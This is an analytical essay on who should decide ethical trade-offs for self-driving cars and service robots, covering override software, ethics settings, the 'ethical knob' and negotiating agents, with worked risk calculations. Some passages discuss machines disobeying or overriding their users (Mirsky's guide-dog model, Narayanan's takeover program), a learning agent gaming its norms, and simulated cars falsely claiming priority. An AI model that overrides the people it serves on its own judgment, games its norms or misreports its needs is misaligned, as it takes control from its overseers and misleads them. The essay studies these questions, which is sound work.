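Suppose there is time to ask the occupant, who has the final say over the three invented manoeuvres. Choosing A over B would raise the pedestrian's risk by more than it lowers the occupant's. Many occupants would not choose A, but nothing in the arrangement prevents it. The pedestrian is equally capable of understanding the decision and answering for it, and would probably choose B. The argument that moral decisions need a person is therefore no reason to prefer the occupant. Drivers of ordinary cars have always had some of this power over strangers because of how cars developed, which does not justify building it into new ones.

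None of the three manoeuvres would hurt a remote operator, so the operator's own safety is no reason to favour A. The operator could also have training that most occupants lack. But the operator sees the street only through the car's sensors and works for a company whose customers are inside the car. Remote operators seem best suited to slow decisions, such as whether to edge past a delivery van while people are unloading it.

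The maker has months to decide, can compare thousands of possible encounters, and knows the system better than anyone else. A decision is also easier to trace to a named engineer who approved it than to an occupant's reflexes. But the maker sells cars to occupants, not pedestrians, which gives it a commercial reason to favour A. It also has to decide without seeing the particular street. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that no one clearly answers for it.

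Supporters of meaningful human control can reply that the person with the final say need not be in or near the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, programmers, policy-makers or legislators instead of the operator's. They suggest that an automated car should obey all the traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar reading of them. If the law capped the risk that a car may impose on people outside it, a car that refused to perform A and performed C would be tracking the legislators' reasons, and so would remain under human control even though it disobeyed the only person on board. Planners could also satisfy the tracking condition without improving the software, by giving automated cars separate lanes where they never meet a pedestrian.

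This reply removes the occupant's special power, but it leaves open whose reasons should count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given car meets it, because they disagree about which norms the car should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. By the same reasoning, a car built to protect its occupant whatever the harm to pedestrians could satisfy both conditions. The reply works best when legislators have already ruled on the conflict, but in that case the view is hard to distinguish from the view that one public rule should bind every system.

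### When software should overrule a person

The case against this view begins with situations in which the person is plainly about to do harm. In *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control*, Narayanan (2019) designed a program to judge when a car may take control from its driver and when it should give control back. The program uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Speed counts entirely as low risk at 40 mph or below and entirely as high risk at 80 mph or above. At 70 mph, it counts as high risk to degree 0.75 and low risk to degree 0.25. The program rates the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's position in its lane similarly.

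Two sets of rules then apply. The first covers whether taking control is right, as a matter of duty, and the second whether it is good, given the effect on the driver's autonomy. In both, taking control is justified if distance, lane position and speed are all high risk, and unjustified if all three are low risk. A rule applies only to the degree that its least-met condition is met. If distance and lane position are fully high risk, but a speed of 70 mph is high risk only to degree 0.75, the rule for taking over applies to degree 0.75. A final stage combines the two results into a score. At 6 or more the car should take over, below 5 the driver should have control, and anything between is a grey area. In a simulated run, 61 of 308 readings fell in the range for taking over and 20 in the grey area.

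Under these rules, good lane-keeping can prevent the takeover rule from applying even when a driver is about to crash. If a driver is doing 90 mph just behind a lorry but is perfectly centred in the lane, the rule for taking over does not apply because lane position is low risk. The rule against taking over does not apply either, because speed and distance are high risk, so the program puts the case in the grey area. Narayanan chose the numbers for demonstration and invites designers to change them, but different numbers would not fix this fault, which comes from requiring all three risks to be high at once.

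Narayanan also applied the method to a car that must either hit a child in the road or swerve and probably kill an adult on the pavement. Under the resulting rules, the car swerves for a person aged 20 or younger, unless swerving is very likely to be fatal, and brakes and goes straight on if the person ahead is over 30. Narayanan calls the starting principles uncontroversial and argues that the program avoids human prejudice by generating its own data. But the program worked out the consequences of a moral view that its designer had supplied, including the principle that avoiding a young pedestrian is good, and many people would dispute that age should count at all.

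*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) makes a more general argument for override. Its model is the guide dog, which trainers teach to refuse a command to cross when a car is coming. A machine would need five steps to do the same: keep a standing goal such as the user's safety, interpret the immediate instruction, infer the plan behind it, check that plan against both the goal and the instruction, and mediate if they conflict. Mediation can mean asking a question, proposing an alternative or, if necessary, refusing. It need not wait for an emergency. A guide robot might accept the next turn as safe but infer that the route leads to a crossing its user cannot manage, and suggest another way while there is still time to discuss it.

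A guide dog and its handler both want the handler to be safe. Mirsky recommends studying disobedience first in teams like this, whose members fully share their objectives. That excludes the occupant and the pedestrian, whose interests can conflict. In one of Mirsky's own examples, a car might break the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical crisis, which would help the passenger but endanger everyone the car passes. Software that can disobey might therefore protect a pedestrian from the occupant, but it might also break a rule that protects the pedestrian.

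Override by software can be compatible with meaningful human control. Mirsky wants human designers to keep ultimate control, including setting the thresholds at which a machine may act against instructions. If a named person sets such a threshold, understands its effects and answers for them, the override can satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, likewise object only to systems that can develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. Opponents of override insist that a person must approve each decision as it arises, as some critics of autonomous weapons do for each attack.

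### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of several AI companies argued in public that month about a much larger transfer of control, in which people would willingly step aside for AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that losing all control over the future would be a terrible trade even for a cure for cancer.

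Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. In February he had told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

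The distinction works well for most of what a driving system does, such as keeping to its lane or finding a route. It is harder to apply to the choice between A and C, which is part of driving but also determines how much danger a stranger must accept for the occupant's benefit. Legislatures already decide questions of that kind when they set speed limits.

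## The view that users should choose their own system's ethics

Legislatures leave some decisions about risk to each person, such as whether to take up rock climbing or refuse an operation. Some philosophers and lawyers think that users, rather than the maker or the state, should also make the moral choices that determine how their car behaves in a crash. Users would choose beforehand through an ethics setting, an adjustable preference for how the system trades one person's interests against another's.

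### The argument from personal autonomy

The philosopher Jason Millar argues for this view using what he calls the tunnel problem. A car with one occupant is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls in the road ahead. The car can either hit the child or hit the tunnel wall and kill the occupant. Writing for the robotics website Robohub, Millar compares a designer who programs the car's choice to a doctor who treats a patient without consent. Medical ethicists condemn this as paternalism because it takes away the patient's autonomy. Cancer patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and Millar sees no reason why drivers should have less say over a decision that could kill them.

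Millar developed the argument in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). A car that makes such a decision acts as someone's proxy, and he thinks it should act for the occupant, whose life is directly at risk, rather than the manufacturer. In his view, designers should therefore offer options where they reasonably can and explain the moral consequences. They should also make the settings easy to change, since a user who finds this too much trouble leaves the decision to the designer.

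This argument is persuasive when the occupant wants to accept the harm themselves. Someone who would rather die than hit a child has good reason to object to a car that hits the child anyway. But an occupant who tells the car to protect its passengers at any cost puts the child's life at risk, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own. The child's life is as directly at stake as the occupant's, so Millar's test gives the child an equal claim to decide.

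In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović objects to selfish settings on the Kantian ground that they use other people merely as a means. A customer also uses a delivery driver as a means of getting a pizza, but the driver has agreed to this and earns a wage. Nobody can assume that the driver would also agree to be run over to keep the customer's car from hitting a truck.

### The ethical knob

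Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a self-driving car with a three-position dial. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it minimises the number of deaths and settles ties by a preset rule or at random. The user could turn the dial before any trip, for example when travelling with a child. If the passengers are in no danger and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one, it minimises deaths whatever the setting.

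Much of their case for the knob is legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who harm someone to escape a serious danger they did not cause, if the harm is proportionate to the danger. A driver who kills a pedestrian because the only alternative was to die may be able to use it. A programmer who chose that outcome in advance was never in danger, so it is disputed whether the defence would apply. Contissa and colleagues believe that no jurisdiction would let a programmer sacrifice several pedestrians to save one passenger. With a knob, the user in danger also makes the choice, so the defence may apply again, although the user might still have to pay compensation.

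It is unclear whether the defence would still apply to a choice made in advance. One reason to excuse a driver who has a second to live is that few people could do better under such pressure, but an owner who sets a dial at home is under no pressure. Contissa and colleagues accept that timing also matters because the law may treat a driver less harshly for failing to swerve than for swerving into someone, whereas a person who chooses a setting in advance has chosen the result deliberately in both cases.

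### Favouring occupants as a duty to customers

A maker could also favour the occupant without offering a choice of ethics settings, and argue that it owes this to its customers. They have paid for the car, trusted it with their lives, and given up the control they might have used to save themselves. The maker has no such relationship with passers-by.

In October 2016, *Car and Driver* reported that Mercedes-Benz had adopted this policy and that all its future Level 4 and Level 5 cars would "prioritize saving the people they carry" (quoted in WGBH, 2016). The magazine's source was Christoph von Hugo, a manager responsible for driver assistance systems. According to Fortune (2016), he reasoned that because crashes are so chaotic, the software should put first the lives over which it has the most direct control.

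After a public outcry, Mercedes said the quoted comments were incorrect, and that it would be wrong and possibly illegal for a car to choose to harm one person in the hope of sparing another, Motor Authority reported. Its parent company, Daimler, said the interview had left out some of von Hugo's words. Daimler also said that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh the value of human lives, according to DRIVEN Car Guide's *Future safety*. The remark is therefore poor evidence of Mercedes's plans.

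Von Hugo's reported argument is about uncertainty rather than loyalty. If it is fairly certain that a car can save its occupant, but unclear what will happen to people outside, protecting the occupant may save more lives overall. That reasoning does not support manoeuvre A in the invented encounter, where everyone knows the risks. A gives the occupant a risk of 1 in a million and the pedestrian a risk of 6 in a million, while B gives the occupant a risk of 4 in a million and the pedestrian a risk of 1 in a million. A duty to customers could justify A only if it allowed the maker to put strangers in danger for a customer's benefit. Ordinary duties of protection do not allow this. For example, a bodyguard must take more care of a client than of a bystander, but may not push the bystander into the line of fire.

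### A dial applied to three manoeuvres

Because the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial that divides a total weight of 1 between the passenger's life and the other person's. Suppose the passenger's life has a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's has 0.4. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight on has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian. Multiplying each chance by its weight gives 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight on, so the car takes the lower score and swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 0.7, going straight on would score 0.28 and the car would go straight on. With equal weights, it would still swerve.

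The same method works for the three invented manoeuvres. Let w be the weight on the occupant's risk and 1 − w the weight on the pedestrian's. A scores w + 6(1 − w), or 6 − 5w. B scores 4w + (1 − w), or 1 + 3w. C, which gives each person a risk of 3, always scores 3. The car performs the manoeuvre with the lowest score.

| w | A | B | C | Manoeuvre performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 6 | 1 | 3 | B |
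| 0.25 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 3 | B |
| 0.5 (impartial) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | B |
| 0.625 | 2.875 | 2.875 | 3 | A or B |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3 | A |
| 1 (egoist) | 1 | 4 | 3 | A |

The choice switches from B to A at w = 0.625, which corresponds to the five-thirds ratio mentioned earlier. No setting selects C. A fleet that performed A in a third of encounters and B in the rest would expose its occupants to an average risk of 3, the same as under C, but its pedestrians to an average of only 2.67. This mixture scores better than C at every setting below w = 1, where the two tie. Since the mixture's score is an average of A's and B's, at least one of those must also beat C.

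Supporters of C would reply that nobody faces the average risk, because in each encounter one person bears much more of the danger than the other. A linear dial does not account for that gap, since it trades one person's risk against the other's at the same rate however large the gap is.

A user who cares about equal risk would need a second control, such as a penalty of k for each point of difference between the two risks. With equal weights, A would score 3.5 + 5k and B 2.5 + 3k, while C would stay at 3, so the car would perform C whenever k was more than one-sixth. Contissa and colleagues discuss a rule that protects whoever is worst off, but find it counterintuitive when the harm is death, because it can raise the expected number of deaths.

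### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that people will be less safe if they choose their own settings than if everyone has to use the same one. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, set out the reasoning. Each person faces what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, choosing between a car that protects its occupants above all and a car that minimises harm to everyone. The protective car is safer for its owner whatever other people choose. Owners who would accept some risk for the common good, but do not want selfish drivers to exploit them, eventually switch too. Everyone then has a protective car and is worse off than if all the cars minimised harm.

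*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises an example from Gogoll and Müller in which one car carries two people, another carries one, and everyone in one car or the other must die. If both cars minimise harm, the person travelling alone always dies, so there is 1 death. If each car protects its own occupants and chance decides which car is lost, the expected number of deaths is 1.5.

The invented encounter has the same structure if people may choose only A or B and spend equal time in cars and on foot. The table shows one person's expected serious injuries over a million encounters as an occupant and a million as a pedestrian.

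| | Everyone else's car performs A | Everyone else's car performs B |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car performs A** | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| **Own car performs B** | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Choosing A gives the owner 3 fewer injuries in either column. If everyone chooses A for this reason, each person ends up with 7 injuries instead of the 5 they could all have had.

This result holds only if owners care mainly about their own safety, or would give some of it up only if others did the same. A German survey by Krügel casts some doubt on this first condition, since participants accepted some risk to themselves for the sake of other road users. The result also requires that one owner's choice has no influence on anyone else's, and that selfish settings carry no penalty.

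The assumption that people spend equal time in cars and on foot matters most here. Let q be the share of a person's encounters in which they are the occupant. Their expected injuries per million encounters are 6 − 5q if every car performs A and 1 + 3q if every car performs B. These are the dial's formulas with q in place of w. They are equal at q = 0.625, so anyone who is the occupant in more than 62.5% of their encounters is safer if everyone chooses A. Someone who drives everywhere is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma and has no selfish reason to want a common rule. This makes Gogoll and Müller's argument stronger for crashes between cars, where people can more easily imagine themselves on either side, than for encounters with pedestrians. To persuade habitual drivers to accept B, its supporters would have to appeal to fairness.

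### Limits, insurance and liability

Those who want users to choose can accept limits on the available settings. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, recounts that the philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose them on racist grounds. Millar agrees that some options should be unavailable, such as a setting that makes the car go straight on only when the person in its way is a woman. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which everyone's car stays within common boundaries but users may be more altruistic than the rules require. This fits the autonomy argument well because it lets people take risks for others but does not let them impose extra risk. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) also defends a mixture of personal and mandatory settings, drawing on research into how the presentation of options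 affects what people choose.

In the invented encounter, any cap on w below 0.625 would rule out A and end the prisoner's dilemma. But every car would then perform B, so the user's remaining freedom would make no difference. The switching point would differ in other encounters, and a regulator would need to know many of these points before choosing a cap.

An insurer could instead charge more for selfish settings, as Contissa and colleagues expect. In the prisoner's dilemma table, A saves its owner 3 injuries per million encounters. If owners had to pay more for A than avoiding those injuries was worth to them, B would be the better choice whatever other people did. But rich people can usually pay more for safety than poor people. Some would keep A at almost any premium, and a pedestrian's risk would then depend partly on the wealth of the approaching car's occupants.

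Liability could deter the most extreme settings. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who gives their own life 0.95 of the weight. The car would then kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death. They doubt this would be legal and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. If a knob permitted an illegal choice, both the user and the maker would be liable, which would give makers a reason to restrict the knob. Liability would work less well for A and B, because an injured pedestrian would struggle to prove that a difference of five in a million caused the injury.

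### Hard ethics, soft ethics and ethical profiles

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics offers a more general way to limit users' choices. Hard ethics is what law and regulation require, and soft ethics covers the moral choices that remain once the law is obeyed. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation safety rules are hard ethics. How much the drone may disturb wildlife or intrude on residents' privacy to get better data is soft ethics, and reasonable people differ on it. Autili and colleagues therefore think designers should specify how the drone will collect, update and apply people's preferences while it operates, rather than settle the question in advance.

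Two Italian projects have tried to give users this kind of control. Exosoul aims to build a "software exoskeleton", a personal program that mediates between its user and digital services according to the user's moral preferences (*Exosoul*, 2022). The second project, HALO, ran from September 2023 to September 2025. SWEN Research Group's *HALO* describes a tool that would let users express preferences about matters such as privacy or dignity and also adjust how autonomy is divided among AI components, software agents and people. For example, a user might let an office assistant arrange meetings alone but require it to ask before showing the user's calendar to an outsider. Melis, de Sanctis and Inverardi (2025) propose in *Hybrid Autonomy* that a system should also adjust its own level of control as the context and the ethical considerations change.

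These are mostly designs and proposals. A related design in *A Reference Architecture for Ethical-aware Autonomous Systems* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2025) has been through expert interviews and a scenario-based evaluation, which can expose gaps in a plan but cannot show how users would behave.

All of them depend on an ethical profile, a stored ranking of the user's moral preferences by context. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) lists three ways to create this profile: the user can state preferences at registration, the software can start from standard defaults and adapt them, or it can learn from the user's feedback. In its example, a user gives people with health conditions a priority of 5 and anyone with a small child a priority of 4. In Exosoul's first experiment, Alfieri and colleagues used a questionnaire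 to assign each user a default profile, which the software would then customise as ethical questions arose.

*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a later Exosoul questionnaire with 13 everyday scenarios. In one, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down just as the user is leaving, and a clerk starts to write out numbers by hand. Users answer yes or no when asked if they would stop and help, then rate from 1 to 5 how much four factors affected their answer: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their own experience and respect for the law. Scenarios are grouped by which of these factors they put pressure on, which gives 16 possible categories. The software would apply what it learned from one scenario to every other scenario in the same category, including ones the user has never faced.

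That is a large step, because someone who would give a clerk ten minutes might not accept a higher risk of serious injury for a stranger, even though both choices weigh the user's interests against another person's. Donati and colleagues also need a way to discard answers that do not match the respondent's ratings, which they have not yet built. They would discard the answer of someone who helps the clerk but rates the consequences for others as 1, although that person may have helped out of habit.

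In another scenario, users say whether they would steal fruit from a private park. Those who say yes and give the law a low rating count as "law defying". But theft is a matter of hard ethics, so software that must stay within the law could not act on this preference.

If the law allows all three manoeuvres in the invented encounter, the choice among them is a matter of soft ethics, and the car would follow the occupant's profile. The pedestrian may have equally strong preferences, but the car has no record of them. If the law capped the pedestrian's risk at 3, A would be ruled out, and the car would perform B if w was below two-thirds and C if it was above. The most selfish occupants would then get the manoeuvre that divides the risk equally, because it was the safest one left for them. Autili and colleagues propose that software negotiate on behalf of everyone a decision affects, including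 people who do not use the system, so that the pedestrian's preferences would count too.

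## The view that agents should negotiate for the people they serve

On this view, each person a decision affects would have an agent that held their ethical profile, and the agents would exchange offers until one gave way or they agreed on terms. Supporters see no need to impose a single ranking of values, whether from the car's owner, its maker or the state.

In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) argue that robots sharing public spaces should negotiate for the people they serve. People's ethics differ, and one person's priorities change from place to place. Someone who would let an injured stranger go first in a hospital may not do so at an airport with a flight to catch, so any agreement has to fit the situation. People could sometimes agree by talking, but they may be in separate cars, speak different languages or prefer not to discuss their health with strangers.

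### How two robots reach an agreement

RobEthiChor deals with two robots that need the same thing at the same time. The robots negotiate only over matters of soft ethics. In the main example, they are guiding Alice's and Bob's wheelchairs through an airport. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is an elderly man who is late for his flight. They arrive together at a lift that can take only one of them.

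Each robot holds its user's ethical profile, made up of graded dispositions such as "give precedence to elderly people". It also has information about the context, such as the place and the flight time, and about the user's status, which is a list of conditions that are currently true or false, such as "injured". A true condition activates the matching disposition. The negotiation then runs as follows:

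1. One robot proposes that its user go first and discloses one of the user's conditions as a reason, generally starting with the one that its user's profile grades highest.
2. The other robot works out what the offer is worth on its own user's profile.
3. If the result is above zero, it accepts and its user waits. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer, disclosing one of its own user's conditions.
4. Each robot adds one more condition every time its turn comes round. A robot with nothing left to disclose sends an empty offer, which lets the other continue.
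5. If both run out, the negotiation ends and a default rule decides, such as first come, first served.

The value of an offer in step 2 is

U = G(conditions the sender has disclosed) − G(all the receiver's own conditions)

where G adds up the grades in the receiver's profile.

Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly. Alice grades elderly people at 2, and Memon and colleagues score her own claim at 4, so the offer is worth −2 and her robot rejects it. (Their table grades injury at 3 in the airport, which would make the offer worth −1, and her robot would still reject it.) Alice's robot replies that she is injured. Bob's robot rejects this because his flight is about to board and the gate has changed. It then adds the emergency, which Alice grades at 5. The offer is now worth 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, so her robot accepts and Bob takes the lift.

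Neither robot has access to the other user's profile, and the protocol doesn't require a 5 from Alice to mean the same as a 5 from Bob, which avoids one difficulty with combining the occupant's and the pedestrian's scales. Alice's robot gives way only when Alice's own grades favour Bob, which is close to asking for her consent.

However, the robots do not bargain in the ordinary sense, because each offer adds a reason for the same demand and no robot can propose a compromise or offer something in return. This method suits deciding who uses a lift, where one person has to go first, better than choosing among manoeuvres that divide risk in different ways.

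### Trials with invented users

Memon and colleagues ran the software on two small wheeled robots. They invented ten users whose profiles covered 17 of 27 possible dispositions and statuses, and had every pair negotiate four times each in an airport and a hospital setting. The robots reached agreement in 140 of 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of 180 hospital runs (73.3%). For 16 of the 45 pairs, the result depended on the setting. A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 seconds at most, over four to nine rounds.

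Every result matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles. This confirms that the software applies its rule correctly, but not that the rule is good or that real people would accept the results. The rate of agreement also depends on how generous the researchers made their invented users.

The trials used more detailed versions of Alice and Bob. Alice is now pregnant as well as injured, and Bob has health problems and does not speak the local language well. Their robots could not agree at the airport. Using the published grades, Alice's claim scores 13 points and Bob's 10 under her profile, while his scores 14 and hers 9 under his profile. (These totals assume that prenatal care and age-related health problems both count as general medical needs, which reproduces the published outcomes.) Memon and colleagues describe their method as utilitarian, but a utilitarian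 who added the two profiles together would send Bob first, by 24 points to 22. The default rule decides instead because the protocol never adds the profiles together.

### One robot with several users

A single robot faces a similar conflict when someone interrupts it to ask for help. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, published in June 2026, adapts the protocol so that one robot makes the offers for both people, switching between their profiles.

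In its example, a robot in a shopping centre is guiding a different Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. A different Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for the pharmacy. Three of their published ranks matter.

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The person who interrupts makes the first offer. Bob's age scores 2 on Alice's profile, compared with 7 for her own two conditions, so the robot rejects the offer on her behalf. It then discloses that she has a child. The child scores 5 on Bob's profile, compared with 4 for his age, so he accepts and the robot stays with Alice.

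The order of disclosure can change the outcome. If the robot discloses Alice's urgency first, that scores 3 against Bob's 4, and he rejects it. Under RobEthiChor he would then send an empty offer, and Alice's side could add the child for a total of 8. The newer framework's published rule has no empty offer, so the negotiation ends because Bob has no second condition to disclose, and the default rule applies. First come, first served would leave the robot with Alice. But if Alice had interrupted Bob, it would leave the robot with him, even though both profiles favour Alice.

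The researchers tested the framework in simulation, with a robot that faced two rooms and drove to the one requested by the user it chose. They invented ten users and ran all 45 pairs twice, swapping who interrupted whom. All 90 results matched the answers they had worked out by hand. In separate speed tests, with up to 100 dispositions per profile, the robot usually responded within about 1.5 seconds, including about one second to load the second user's data.

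One robot holds both profiles, so it could compare the totals without any rounds of negotiation. The paper defends the rounds on the grounds that they make the decision easier to explain and limit how much the robot discloses. The first reason is stronger, because the robot already has everyone's data, although it deletes what it no longer needs. For three or more users, the paper suggests running several two-person negotiations and combining the results. It leaves open what the robot should do if several newcomers agree that one of them should go first and the current user disagrees.

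### Arguments instead of offers

Under either protocol, a reason counts for as many points as the other person gives it, and nobody can challenge it. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) instead propose a method that tests reasons against objections. Their software adviser contains an "avatar" for each stakeholder, including the maker, the law and the users. Each avatar is a set of rules that the stakeholder supplies beforehand, because stakeholders cannot be on call whenever the system has to decide.

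Suppose a building's software detects marijuana smoke in a place where the drug is illegal except for medical use. The state's avatar argues that this is a crime, so the software should call the police. That argument attacks the household's argument for handling the matter privately. If the building is a hospital, there may be a further argument that the smoker is a patient with medical permission, so there is no crime. Jiminy accepts an argument only if no other argument attacks it or if Jiminy has rejected every argument that does. Nothing attacks the argument from medical permission, so Jiminy accepts it and rejects the state's argument for calling the police. Jiminy has then rejected every argument that attacks the household's, so it accepts the household's argument too.

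Jiminy has three ways to resolve a dilemma. It first looks at how the stakeholders' existing arguments relate to one another. If that fails, it combines their rules, which can produce arguments that no single stakeholder could make. For example, the law might allow medical use without naming any patients, while the hospital knows which patients qualify. As a last resort, Jiminy applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context.

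This method does not add weak reasons together, so three stakeholders whose arguments Jiminy has rejected cannot outvote one whose argument stands. In RobEthiChor, by contrast, every extra condition adds points. Jiminy can also explain its recommendation by listing the arguments that survived. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, a longer version of the work, add that written rules let the public inspect what each stakeholder has asked for. But the surviving arguments may support two or more options equally well. If Jiminy then resorts to its rules of precedence, it still relies on a ranking that somebody has imposed.

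The stakeholders must also foresee the situations that their rules cover. In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) notes that this type of reasoning often struggles in large environments where the effects of an action are uncertain. A busy street is one such environment. Alcaraz instead trains an agent by trial and error while argumentation-based advisers judge whether it has broken a norm. Alcaraz has tested this approach in simulated taxi environments, and also warns of "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games its norms rather than following them as the designer intended.

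*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) presents Caesar, a model for groups of people and agents who decide together. Each agent checks a request in three ways. For example, if someone asks a care-home robot to increase a patient's medicine, the robot checks whether the dose would do harm, whether the sender has the authority to change it, and how far it trusts the sender. A record of these checks helps investigators find out how a bad decision came about.

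Caesar deliberately leaves open how a group should combine conflicting ethical views. In one of its examples, staff and robots must decide which patients get scarce medicine, and if they can't agree, no patient gets any. Frasheri and colleagues treat who should have priority as an open problem. A negotiation needs an answer, or at least a default that is less harmful than deadlock.

### False claims of need

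When a claim of need gets someone served sooner, people have a reason to lie. Frasheri and colleagues simulated five cars at a junction where the traffic light turns green for any car that announces it has priority, as an ambulance would. They tested four cases, with and without a real priority car and with and without a car that falsely claims priority, and ran each case 800 times. On average, the car making the false claim reached its destination sooner and delayed the others, including the real priority car.

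Even a small exaggeration can change a result. In the hospital trials of RobEthiChor, Alice went first, and the conditions she declared included stress in crowds. The table compares the scores with and without that condition, using the published grades and the same assumption about medical needs as before.

| | Alice's profile: her claim v Bob's | Bob's profile: her claim v his | Who goes first |
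|---|---|---|---|
| Alice declares crowd stress | 17 v 16 | 14 v 13 | Alice |
| Alice does not declare it | 14 v 16 | 13 v 13 | Bob |

The condition adds only 1 point on Bob's profile, but that is enough to make his robot give way. Without it, Alice's robot would give way instead.

One reply is to verify the claims that most affect the outcome. In the self-negotiation framework, the robot can scan a boarding pass to confirm that a passenger is late, and it can detect some other conditions with its sensors. But a passenger who is stressed by crowds carries no equivalent document. If the robot ignored whatever it couldn't verify, people with invisible conditions would be at a disadvantage, but if it demanded medical evidence, they would have to give up their privacy to be believed. The framework assumes that users cooperate, and its designers leave deliberate deception to future work.

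A second reply relies on reputation. Frasheri and colleagues suggest that cars keep records of what other cars have told them, which would eventually expose a car that claims priority only on some days. The records might deter repeated lying, but they would expose the lie too late to help the ambulance.

### Bargaining power and default rules

Users can also gain an advantage by changing their grades, without lying about their condition. In the same hospital case, Bob grades precedence for pregnant people at 3. If he lowered it to 2, Alice's claim would tie with his at 13 and his robot would no longer give way. Hers wouldn't either, so the conflict would be settled first come, first served. Bob would then win whenever he arrived first instead of always losing, and the change would never weaken his own claims because he can't become pregnant.

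The designers of the self-negotiation framework reply that grades apply to everyone, so a user who ranks urgency highly must also give way to other people's urgency. This limits selfishness over needs that anyone may sometimes have, but it is less effective when a condition is permanent. For example, an elderly man can rank age above everything else and benefit every time he meets someone younger.

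The default rule matters even more. Suppose the occupant and the pedestrian in the invented encounter each had an agent that tried only to reduce that person's risk. If the car performed A whenever the agents failed to agree, the occupant's agent would have no reason to accept B or C, since both are more dangerous for the occupant. If the default were B, the pedestrian's agent would refuse everything else.

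The agents would have something to negotiate about only if the default was bad for both people. Suppose the default was a violent stop that gave each person a risk of 5 in a million. The pedestrian's agent would reject A, which gives the pedestrian a risk of 6 in a million, so whoever wrote the default would have ruled out A before the negotiation began. Both people would be safer under B or C than under the default. The occupant's agent would push for C and the pedestrian's agent for B, so C would be a possible outcome, which it was not under any setting of the linear ethical knob.

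### Too little time

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 9 metres during an average RobEthiChor negotiation and about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds that the self-negotiating robot needs. Either distance could determine whether the car stops in time or hits someone. Cars might have faster computers and connections than these robots. RobEthiChor's delay comes mostly from exchanging messages, and running the negotiation on an external computer roughly halved the delay.

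RobEthiChor sets no deadline for an agreement. Memon and colleagues suggest that as a deadline approached, robots could disclose all their users' conditions, accept less favourable offers, or give up and use the default. Full disclosure would remove the privacy that the gradual method protects. If robots gave up, they would use the default in the most dangerous encounters, just as the office assistant Friday acted alone when waiting would be very harmful.

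Negotiation is more practical when waiting does little harm, such as when two cars want the same parking space or meet in a narrow street. Two taxi companies could agree in advance on how their cars should handle sudden encounters, but neither could make such an agreement with every pedestrian.

### The pedestrian without an agent

A pedestrian usually has no agent to negotiate for them. RobEthiChor and the self-negotiation framework both serve people who have supplied a profile through an app, and Memon and colleagues do not consider third parties. If two cars negotiated over which should swerve, they could reach an agreement that suited the occupants of both but endangered a passer-by, who had the most to lose and no part in the negotiation.

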